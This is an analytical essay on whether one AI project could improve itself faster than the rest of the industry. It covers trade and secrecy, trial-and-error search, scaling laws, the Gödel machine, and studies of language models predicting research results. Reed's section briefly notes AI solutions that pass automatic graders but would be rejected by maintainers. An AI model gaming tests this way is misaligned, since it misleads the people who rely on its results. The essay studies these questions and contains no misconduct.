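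A system does better alone than by trading only if working on itself is the fastest way to improve. As an illustration, suppose that a system's capability is the square root of the product of its hardware and software, and that it has ten units of effort to divide between earning money for chips and improving its own code. An even split gives a capability of √(5 × 5) = 5. Spending nine units on code and one on chips gives √(9 × 1) = 3. If the system spends all ten on code, its capability is zero because it has no chips to run the code on.

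Hanson is right that a completely isolated project would lose its revenue, but the system in this example trades and can still keep its algorithms secret. AI developers do something similar when they sell access to a model without publishing all the details of how they trained it. A single winner is much less likely if good algorithms are also for sale, because any rival could then buy the parts of a leading system.

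### Improvement without a self-improving agent

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, K. Eric Drexler questions whether improvement needs a single AI agent. He treats AI as a range of services that each do some task. Developing new AI capabilities is also a task, so a general ability to develop them can be a service too. On this view, general intelligence amounts to that ability, and new capabilities can appear without any system modifying itself.

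For example, one service might write training code, a second produce practice problems and a third test the results. Together they could build a better translation system without changing themselves. They could also build a better version of the service that writes the code, which would complete a loop of self-improvement even though no service had rewritten itself.

Different firms could own Drexler's services and sell their use to each other, so the services fit an industry well. But one firm could also own them all and share every result between them, and that firm would count as a single system in this dispute. Drexler's argument removes a reason for thinking that progress must come from one agent, but it does not settle whether one owner could improve faster than the rest of the industry. The argument also does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim that one mind with all the relevant knowledge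 would notice connections that separate specialists miss.

### Losses inside a large project

Nathan Lambert makes a more recent case in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but thinks a runaway loop requires three things: models must be able to keep building better models, each round must bring larger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it grows. He expects friction to undermine all three, making progress more linear than exponential.

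One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says that getting the last 1–3% of performance is over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. He is describing how developers train current models, and his point is close to Hanson's about details.

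Adding more agents also helps less and less. Agents that run on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that only some people can get more from 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n workers, and the rest must run in sequence, then

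speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a research project can run in parallel, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand still fall just short of ten times. (The 90% is illustrative.)

The last source of friction Lambert names is politics. A developer may let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on small optimisations, but Lambert doubts that its leaders would hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power for experiments that AI runs from start to finish.

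These losses would slow every large developer, so they are mainly an argument against a fast takeoff anywhere. They support the case for faster industry-wide improvement only if they are worse within one project than across several. That could be true of the losses from repeated ideas, since different firms' models may differ more than copies of one model do.

Some evidence now counts against the straight line. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert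 expected AI to help most. Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Skills that come only from use

Even a project that fully automated its research might have nothing for its AI to practise on. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that developers don't have the data to let them practise most jobs. Programming is an exception because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

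Better learning algorithms would not solve the problem if the data don't exist, because an algorithm that needs a thousandth as many examples still needs some. Reed also doubts that a developer could simulate the missing experience, because its AI would have no way to check the simulation against the world. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A sealed-off AI could improve its test scores for years without becoming much better at anything outside the laboratory.

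Reed argues, more speculatively, that whether a new product is good depends partly on what millions of people will choose, which they reveal only when someone offers it to them. A simulator can't copy this information beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only from using AI across the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the optimists' reply. Automated researchers would first generate their own training data and virtual practice environments, then use them to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do and so needs only a little real experience in each new field. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours through this kind of practice.

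But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and the approach has worked best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in maths and programming. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without testing the algorithms on a varied set of real problems. His argument seems strong for skills such as running a company, but much weaker for AI research, where a developer can be its own customer.

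Reed's argument also doesn't guarantee that the gains would spread. If one developer's AI worked in thousands of businesses and sent everything it learned back to one place, it could draw on experience from across the economy without duplicating work as separate systems do. Reed suggests that developers may take over whole lines of business to get the data. His argument rules out an isolated project pulling ahead, but a project with enough customers still could.

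### A project with 1% of the research

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 teams do all of the world's AI research and each produces one useful result a year. One of them, the project, then becomes p times as productive as any other team. The table shows how many new results the project and the rest of the industry can each use in a year, assuming no two teams duplicate work.

| Who can use whose results | The project | The other 99 teams |
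|---|---|---|
| The others share among themselves, and the project is cut off | p | 99 |
| The project uses the others' results and hides its own | 99 + p | 99 |
| Everyone shares | 99 + p | 99 + p |
| Nobody shares | p | 1 each |

Suppose 99 projects share their results, and each produces one result a year. Another project that is cut off from them must be 99 times as productive as each of them to keep pace. If it can use their results while hiding its own, any productivity above zero puts it ahead, but the lead may be small. If it is only as productive as each of the others, it gets 100 results a year against their 99, a lead of about 1%. To gain results twice as fast as they do, it would again have to be 99 times as productive as each of them.

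Compound growth makes less difference than one might expect. Let K be what the others know, and L the extra knowledge that only the project has. If each team's output is proportional to what it knows, then

dK/dt = gK and dL/dt = (pg/99)(K + L)

where g is the growth rate of the others' knowledge. As long as p is below 99, the ratio L/K settles at p/(99 − p). The lead levels off at about 1% if p is 1, 11% if p is 10, and 102% if p is 50. It grows without limit only if p is at least 99. Yudkowsky would object that p shouldn't stay fixed, since the project would use its lead to become still more productive.

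The last row of the table shows the best case for a single system, in which nobody shares. The project then has to beat 99 separate teams rather than one community, and any p above 1 is enough. Bostrom's point about focus has a similar effect. If each result helps only the system it was made for, the other teams can't combine their work even if they publish all of it.

The dispute depends on borrowing and secrecy as well as on intelligence. A project twice as productive as any other team gets 2 results a year if it is cut off from the others, against their combined 99. If it can borrow their results while keeping its own secret, it has 101 against their 99. The secrecy also has to last. If the others get each of its results after a year, its lead never exceeds one year of its own work, or two results.

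## The case that better designs must be found by trial and error

Greater intelligence is the obvious way for a project to become 99 times as productive as its rivals, but it would help much less if nobody, however able, could tell which design will work without running it. In that case, an AI far cleverer than any human researcher could think of more candidates, but it would still have to build them, run them and keep the best.

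### Campbell's argument

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention": people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that do. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, quotes the core of his reasoning. To learn something new, people have to go beyond what anyone already knows. They can't predict from existing knowledge what they will find there, so they have to proceed by "unknowing, non-preadapted fumbling in the dark". Campbell thought this process lay behind every genuine increase in knowledge.

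A search can be blind without being random. A researcher who tries learning rates from lowest to highest is searching blindly if she has no idea which will do best. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, treats blindness as a matter of degree that depends on how much someone knows about an idea's usefulness before trying it. He adds that half a century of argument had not settled whether Campbell was right, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness".

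Cziko, who is sympathetic to Campbell, sees a risk that Campbell's argument becomes true by definition. If "new" knowledge just means knowledge that nobody could have predicted, nobody predicted it. He also thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every good fit comes from trial and error. For example, someone can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks left on it to cut a working key. But Cziko thinks Campbell is right about combinations whose properties nobody can work out from their parts. One of his examples is table salt, which combines a deadly gas and a metal that reacts violently with water.

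The salt example is a little awkward, because chemists can now predict a good deal about a compound before they make it. What people can't predict depends partly on how much they know. So Campbell's argument is good evidence that people once needed trial and error, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will continue to need it.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known evidence from AI itself comes from Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern several times. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then the gains level off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program.

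Most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to computing getting steadily cheaper, which means that methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, keep improving.

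These cases suggest that experts are often wrong about which approach will succeed. They are weaker evidence that nobody can plan a better design. Sutton is mostly writing about what people should build into an AI system, not how they should choose between systems. His rule that general methods improve with more computing power is also a prediction that developers can plan around.

Learning isn't always trial and error either. In backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, the computer works out from each mistake which way to adjust the network's internal numbers, rather than trying adjustments at random. Cziko counts this as an exception to Campbell's theory, although he notes that a network can get stuck and need restarting from new random numbers.

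### Where cleverness helps

The economist Tom Cunningham offers a way to tell when Campbell's argument applies. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay from 2025, treats the possible designs as places in a landscape that nobody can see. Suppose that the height of each place is how well the design works, and that a developer can learn it only by running a test. How much intelligence helps depends on the shape of the land:

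- In a random landscape, the height of one place tells you nothing about any other. Intelligence is useless here, except for remembering where you have already looked. Cziko's example of a thief with a stolen bank card fits this case. There are 10,000 possible PINs and a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, so a genius would need about 5,000 guesses on average, like anyone else.
- In a rugged landscape, places close together have similar heights, but distant places are unrelated. The best guess about an untested design depends only on the nearest tests. This is a simple calculation, so extra intelligence again adds little.
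- In a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant places. Every test then says something about the whole landscape, and a system clever enough to find the pattern can predict designs that nobody has tried.

Cunningham contrasts plant breeding with protein folding. A breeder who keeps the highest-yielding plants from each crop has almost no thinking to do. He is limited by how many plants he can grow and how long they take, so AI wouldn't help. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, but the shape depends on the order of the amino acids in a regular enough way for AI to learn. The creators of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts these shapes, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*).

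But this breeder looks only at yields. A breeder who understood the plants' genes might rule out many crosses before planting anything. The same landscape can therefore look random to one searcher and regular to another who knows more, which weakens the claim that no system, however able, could do better than guess.

It isn't clear whether the landscape of AI research is regular or rugged. Cunningham lists pretraining runs, the main stage of training a language model, among the things that are expensive to evaluate, but he classes algorithm optimisation as regular. He also quotes a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson, which found virtually no progress in nearly half of the algorithm families it examined, while 14% had improved by orders of magnitude more than computer hardware. Anthropic found that one method worked very well on small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones, which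 suggests that at least part of the landscape is rugged.

### How random search works

A developer who doesn't know how design choices affect performance can still do surprisingly well by choosing at random. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed this for the settings of neural networks, such as the learning rate and the number of artificial neurons. At the time, researchers usually adjusted these by hand and with a grid, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. The number of trials multiplies with each added setting, so four values for each of seven settings would take 4^7 = 16,384 trials.

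Random search can tune many settings in the same way as a single learning rate. For each trial, a computer picks a random value for every setting from its range, and the researcher keeps the combination whose trained model does best on examples held back from training.

Random search works better than a grid when only a few settings matter. Say a researcher can run nine trials on two settings, and only the first setting makes a difference. If she chooses values at random, she tests nine different values of the first setting. If she uses a three-by-three grid, she tests only three values, three times each, so six of the trials give her no new information.

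Bergstra and Bengio tested networks with seven settings on eight sets of images, mostly handwritten digits with various distractions. Earlier researchers had searched the same settings with grids of about 100 trials on average. Random search matched or beat those grids in eight trials. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on any one set of images. The learning rate always mattered, but which other settings mattered varied from set to set, so nobody could have designed a single good grid in advance.

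They also compared random search with experts who had tuned a type of network with 32 settings by combining a grid search with adjustments by hand. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. On the other two, the experts' judgement apparently helped. All of these networks were tiny by today's standards, and no developer could afford hundreds of full training runs with randomly chosen settings.

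Bergstra and Bengio also give a formula for the chance of success. If a fraction q of all possible designs is good enough, the chance that at least one of T random tries finds one is

1 − (1 − q)^T

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. For a given q, these odds don't depend on the number of settings.

### The best of many tries

A developer may want the best design she can get rather than one that is good enough. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) works out how good the best of N tries is, using a method that builds on a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum. In Kortum's model, each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best idea so far.

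If N tries are independent and each has a chance F(x) of scoring x or less, the chance that the best of them scores x or less is F(x)^N. Jones shows that, for almost any distribution, the chance that the next try sets a record by beating the best of the previous N is about 1/N. Adding up these chances gives about 7.5 records in the first 1,000 tries and 9.8 in the first 10,000, so the extra 9,000 tries produce only about 2.3 new records.

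The value of a record depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better. The table gives the expected best result for three distributions. These are calculations, not measurements of AI research.

| Number of tries | Normal (standard deviations above the average) | Exponential (multiples of the average) | Pareto with β = 2 (multiples of the average) |
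|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 89 |

With a normal distribution (the bell curve), each tenfold increase in the number of tries raises the best result by less than the one before, first by 1.0 standard deviations, then by about 0.7, then by about 0.6. The gains shrink because the tail gets thinner faster and faster. About one try in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the average, one in 741 is at least three above, and one in 31,600 is at least four above. For a large number of tries N, the best result grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N.

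The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme results are much more common. The largest city sizes and highest incomes roughly follow it. The chance that a try exceeds x is x^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. The best of N tries is roughly the value that one try in N exceeds, so N × x^(−β) ≈ 1, which gives x ≈ N^(1/β). If β is 2, ten times as many tries makes the best result about 3.2 times as good, however many tries came before. After ten tries, the exponential and Pareto columns are almost the same, so a developer could run a fair number of experiments without knowing which distribution her results followed. After 10,000, the best Pareto result is nine times as good as the exponential one.

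Kortum found that if the number of tries grows exponentially, technology keeps growing exponentially only if the distribution of results has a heavy tail. But ideas are often combinations of older ideas, and N ingredients that a recipe can include or leave out make 2^N recipes, so thirty optional changes to a training method would make more than a billion versions. Jones found that if the number of ingredients grew exponentially and researchers could find the best of all the combinations, even a normal distribution would give exponential growth.

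Jones quotes the economist George Akerlof on these combinations: "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Someone still has to find the good ones, and nobody can train a billion large models. Jones prefers the thin-tailed version for the economy as a whole, because Kortum's version predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas, while the numbers of patents and academic papers have risen substantially. That evidence is fairly indirect, and we can infer little from it about AI training methods in particular.

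### Why a cleverer system would still have to wait

The figures in the table are for a single batch of independent tries. Developers can do much better with guided search, where each round tests variations on the best design so far. If quality is normally distributed and every round tests 100 variations that spread equally widely around their starting design, ten rounds would gain about 25 standard deviations, while testing all 1,000 variations in one batch would gain 3.2. Real gains would presumably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, but working in rounds would still be much better than testing one batch.

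The rounds have to happen one after another, though, because each depends on the result of the last, so the length of a test limits how many rounds fit in a year. Suppose a human researcher takes one week to design a change and four weeks to test it. A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast could design the change in about a minute, but the test would still take four weeks. It would complete 13 rounds a year, compared with about ten for the human.

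More chips would allow more tests in each round, but with diminishing returns. Going from 100 tests to 1,000 raises the gain per round from 2.5 standard deviations to 3.2, so ten times the computing power yields less than a third more progress. An industry can run more tests at once than any one of its members, but it can't finish a given test sooner, so slow tests are an argument against a fast takeoff by either a single system or a whole industry.

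Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about science in general. They divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. AI may transform some of these, but experiments and clinical trials could still hold back the whole process for a long time. Their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of research as a whole. This formula understates the problem, since it implies that a tenfold improvement in generating ideas would raise output tenfold even if testing didn't improve. If ideas have to wait to be tested, output can't grow faster than testing does.

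Trial and error takes less time when each test is quick. Claude could make Anthropic's training code 52 times faster partly because running and timing a small piece of code takes little time.

### The objection that search is never blind

The main objection is that researchers choose what to try, usually for good reasons, rather than searching blindly. Cunningham points out that if search were undirected, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Thomas Edison tested many filaments for his light bulb, but he had already worked out that he needed a filament.

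Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, an early AI program that proved theorems, shortened its search by keeping only the steps that made a formula look more like the one it was trying to prove. In a passage that *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* reproduces, Campbell replied that this rule of thumb uses a partial truth that someone has already discovered. The rule also makes the program miss any roundabout proof that has to move away from its target first. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, adds that the knowledge guiding a search is itself the result of earlier trial and error.

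Better designs may have to be found by trial and error, but this doesn't help much in predicting how fast AI could improve. A new system can learn the results of earlier trials from its training data instead of repeating them, just as an engineer can learn them from a textbook.

A better reply is that knowledge improves the odds of each try but doesn't remove the need to test. In a simple model Cunningham describes, a developer has a list of candidates, and evaluating each one takes resources. She ranks them by how good she expects them to be, tests them from the top, and stops when the improvement she expects from another test no longer justifies the resources. A cleverer developer ranks the candidates more accurately. Suppose this raises the chance that each candidate she tests is good enough from 1% to 10%. By Bergstra and Bengio's formula, a 95% chance of success would then take 29 tests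 rather than about 300, though each test would take as long as before.

Better odds could even lead to more testing overall. Cunningham cites a 2023 model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which AI improves an inventor's guesses about what will work. In the model, success tends to come sooner, but spending on research and development rises, presumably because more projects become worth trying.

The reply is much weaker if knowledge can raise the odds well above 10%, and nothing in Campbell's argument rules that out. At 50% per try, five tests give a 97% chance of at least one success. At 95%, one test is usually enough, and it only confirms what the developer expected.

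## The case that planning can replace most of the search

Supporters of planning think understanding can make a designer's guesses good enough to remove most of the search. They point out that engineers in many fields already work this way, and that AI developers have methods for predicting some results before running the experiments.

### Foresight compared with evolution

Yudkowsky compares human designers with natural selection, which is slow as well as blind. He cites standard results for a mutation that gives its bearers a fraction s more surviving offspring than average. Such a mutation has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do it.

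Evolution is also bad at producing changes that depend on each other. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, then A has to become common for some other reason before selection can favour B. A gene C that needs both has to come later still. An engineer can plan the whole design and put in all three parts at once. In a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky says that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, probably because a partly formed wheel is rarely useful.

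Suppose an improvement needs three changes, each useless without the other two, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right one for its place. A random search that tries three changes at a time needs about a billion attempts. Someone who understands how the parts fit together might need only a few. Some settings in AI training also depend on each other, though less strictly. A larger batch size (the number of examples the model sees in each training step) often works best with a higher learning rate, so a developer who changes one setting at a time may reject both.

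Foresight can also rule out candidates without testing them. Garry Kasparov played competitively against Deep Blue, the chess program that beat him, while examining far fewer moves. Yudkowsky puts the figures at about two moves a second for Kasparov and two billion for Deep Blue, though the usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million. Even on the lower figure, Kasparov's judgement made up for a 100-million-fold difference in search.

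Yudkowsky concludes that a design problem should be no harder for intelligent engineers than for natural selection, although evolution has a head start of many millions of years. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about how much search AI research needs. Engineers can plan a wheel because they can use mechanics to predict how it will turn, but nobody has an equally good theory for predicting what a large neural network will learn.

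### The Gödel machine

Planning in its most extreme form would mean never changing anything without a proof that the change helps. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It would work as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, which may be quite bad.
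2. Its code also contains axioms, statements it takes as true, which describe its hardware, its own starting code and the goal that it should pursue. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, Schmidhuber adds whatever the designers know about the machine's environment.
3. A part of the code called the proof searcher works through possible proofs that some rewrite of the machine would serve the goal better.
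4. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that switching to the new code now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites, not just that the new code is better than the old. For this reason, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) claims that each rewrite is "globally optimal", so the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum as Hall feared a lone AI might.

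This guarantee holds only if the axioms are true and a proof exists. Such proofs work well for narrow changes, like the speed-ups an optimising compiler makes, but no Gödel machine is known to have improved a practical AI system.

The main difficulty is writing the axioms. For example, whether halving the learning rate will make a language model better at programming depends on an enormous amount of training text and on what users will ask the model to do, and nobody can describe either precisely enough for a proof. Developers could write axioms about a simplified world instead, but the proof would apply only to that world.

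The number of possible proofs is also enormous. If a proof has 100 steps and the searcher has ten options at each, there are 10^100 sequences to consider. Clever methods would skip most of them, but the machine has to find those methods too. Schmidhuber's machine would therefore still use trial and error, but on proofs instead of designs. His efficiency guarantees also hide large computational overheads. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes an earlier solver that is almost as fast as the best possible method apart from a fixed overhead, which "may be huge". A Gödel machine could remove such overheads, but again only if it could prove that doing so was worthwhile.

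Finally, Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so some useful changes might be impossible to prove useful. Schmidhuber answers that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. But human developers adopt changes that do well in tests, without requiring proof, and so does a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine.

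### Predicting a large model from small ones

AI developers do plan in a more modest way, by using cheap models to predict expensive ones. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as the developer uses more computing power, data or artificial neurons. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used for training and E is the loss that would remain however much the developer used. The developer trains several small models, finds the values of E, A and α that best fit their losses, and reads off the loss of a large one.

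Suppose that three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 2.600, 2.440 and 2.312. The curve through these points has E = 1.8, and the part of the loss above E shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase. The developer can then predict a loss of 2.13 for a run of 10,000 units, having spent about 1% of that amount. The prediction is fairly sensitive to errors, though. If the third loss were 2.320, the curve would give 2.16. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next table.)

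The formula predicts the loss when a developer scales up a known training recipe. It doesn't identify better recipes, and a curve fitted to one recipe doesn't predict the results of another. Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, since two models with the same loss may differ in ability at, for example, long programming tasks.

Scaling laws also show how an improvement can vanish at scale. For example, a new recipe may do better on small models but gain less than the old one from extra computing power.

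| Computing power | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 2.17 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest models would adopt the new recipe and end up with a worse large model, whereas testing three sizes would show the recipe's lead shrinking and make the reversal predictable. The method that Anthropic's agents developed on small models may have lost its lead in a similar way. Testing at several sizes partly solves the problem, but it takes more compute, and it doesn't help if the trend changes beyond the largest size tested.

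Developers can also predict the rest of a training run by fitting a curve to its early part. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares prediction methods. On three collections of pretraining runs, fitting a power law, the kind of curve in the formula above, gave errors 29% to 48% smaller than assuming that the last known value would not change. A language model trained on records of past runs did better, with errors 50% to 77% smaller. But on reinforcement learning runs, the power law was barely better than assuming no change, and the trained model was clearly worse. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

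### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A good learning rate for a small model is often much too high for a large one. In a layer with n inputs, each neuron adds up n weighted values. With the usual training methods, one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by about η × n. If the layer has 16 times as many inputs and the learning rate stays the same, each step moves the sum about 16 times as far, and training may fail. Maximal update parametrisation (muP) corrects for this.

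The remedy is to make the learning rate of these layers proportional to 1/n. If 0.008 is best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. The method also adjusts the starting weights and treats the input and output layers differently, so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. A developer can then find the best settings on a small model and use them on a large one. If a small run uses a thousandth of the compute of a large one, 100 trials on the small model use a tenth of the compute of one large run.

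Someone still has to find the best settings for the small model, usually by trial and error. The formula also doesn't predict how good the large model will be or whether a different design would beat it. The basic argument for it is about width, so adding layers, training for longer or changing the data may need further rules or new tests.

### Predicting which idea will win

Neither method helps much with an idea that nobody has tried at any scale. A planner has to judge such an idea from its description, and researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models can do this.

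In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on most of the tests. Each pair had been compared on at least three tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it look up earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. They also recruited 25 experts, who voted in groups of five on 45 of the pairs.

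In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models with no training for the task. They gave the models a report describing the data and had them compare complete programs that AI agents had written for 26 tasks.

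| Study | Pairs | Comparison | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1,585 from published papers | 51% (GPT-4.1 without the training) | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 on language models | 49% (experts' majority vote) | 64% |
| Wen and colleagues | 33 from unpublished projects | 50% (coin flip) | 64% |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 on language tasks | 61% (GPT-5) | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | 705 from other fields | 46% (GPT-5) | 49% |
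| Zheng and colleagues | 18,438 pairs of programs | 51% (choose the more complex one) | 61.5% |

The percentages aren't fully comparable. Wen and Mule's teams counted a model's answer as correct only if it chose the winning idea both when that idea came first and when it came second, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The experts answered only once, so guessing would score 50%. A model's score of 49% on other fields is therefore well above chance, though a large drop from 77%.

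The win over the experts is less impressive than it looks. The model got 29 of 45 answers right and the experts got 22, but the experts spent only about nine minutes each on a pair. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raises their score to 27. The unpublished projects are a better test, because the model can't have read about them and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. But the sample is small. The model got 21 of 33 right, and flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

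Published papers also contain few failures, and the new method in each usually beats the older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system didn't simply favour newer ideas, but its accuracy fell from 81% to 69%, on average, when superficial features such as complexity pointed to the losing idea. The bigger problem is that real researchers have to choose among many ideas, most of which will fail. When Zheng and colleagues asked a model to rank longer lists of programs, it put the best one first only 31% of the time.

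### Predicting by how much

A developer also needs to know which ideas will help a lot. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent language models to predict the effect of 269 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as recognising dog breeds. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. All five underestimated the large effects.

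Assuming for simplicity that results are normally distributed, a model's top-ranked idea gives on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. The best of 100 ideas would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would be about 1.75 above. A developer without a predictor would need to test about 16 ideas to do as well. Kimi K3's top-ranked idea would only match the best of about three tested ideas.

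These figures come from runs that lasted at most 15 minutes, and each idea ran only once. The models also made some large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that was supposed to make the dog-breed program worse. Opus 5.5 agreed that it would, but the change produced one of the larger improvements.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments from longer projects, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. It also reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the prediction error was unavoidable noise. Models had closed about half the gap between the error from assuming that the score would stay the same and the error from noise alone. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

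Better judgement saves computing power. In the main part of Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Opus 5.5 chose experiments for another AI to carry out, and reached the same score as the best human expert in less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, with a wide range of 1.15 to 4.37). This reflects both how well it predicted results and how well it learned from them. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, so the savings came from adjusting and combining known methods.

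Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured more directly how much choosing helps. At each step, their research agent proposed 15 ideas, and a language model picked one to run. With this selection, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24. Its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running all 15 and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave only 0.748. So even perfect choices would have helped only modestly, because the model could choose only among the ideas the agent proposed.

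### What a predictor saves

To see how prediction and testing work together, suppose that 1 idea in 100 works and a developer uses a predictor to choose which of 10,000 ideas to test. The predictor passes 80% of the good ideas and either 20% or 1% of the bad ones.

| | No predictor | Passes 20% of bad ideas | Passes 1% of bad ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas tested | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Bad ideas tested | 9,900 | 1,980 | 99 |
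| Tests per success | 100 | about 26 | about 2 |

If a share p of all ideas works, and the predictor passes a share g of the good ideas and b of the bad ones, then

tests per success = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (b/g)

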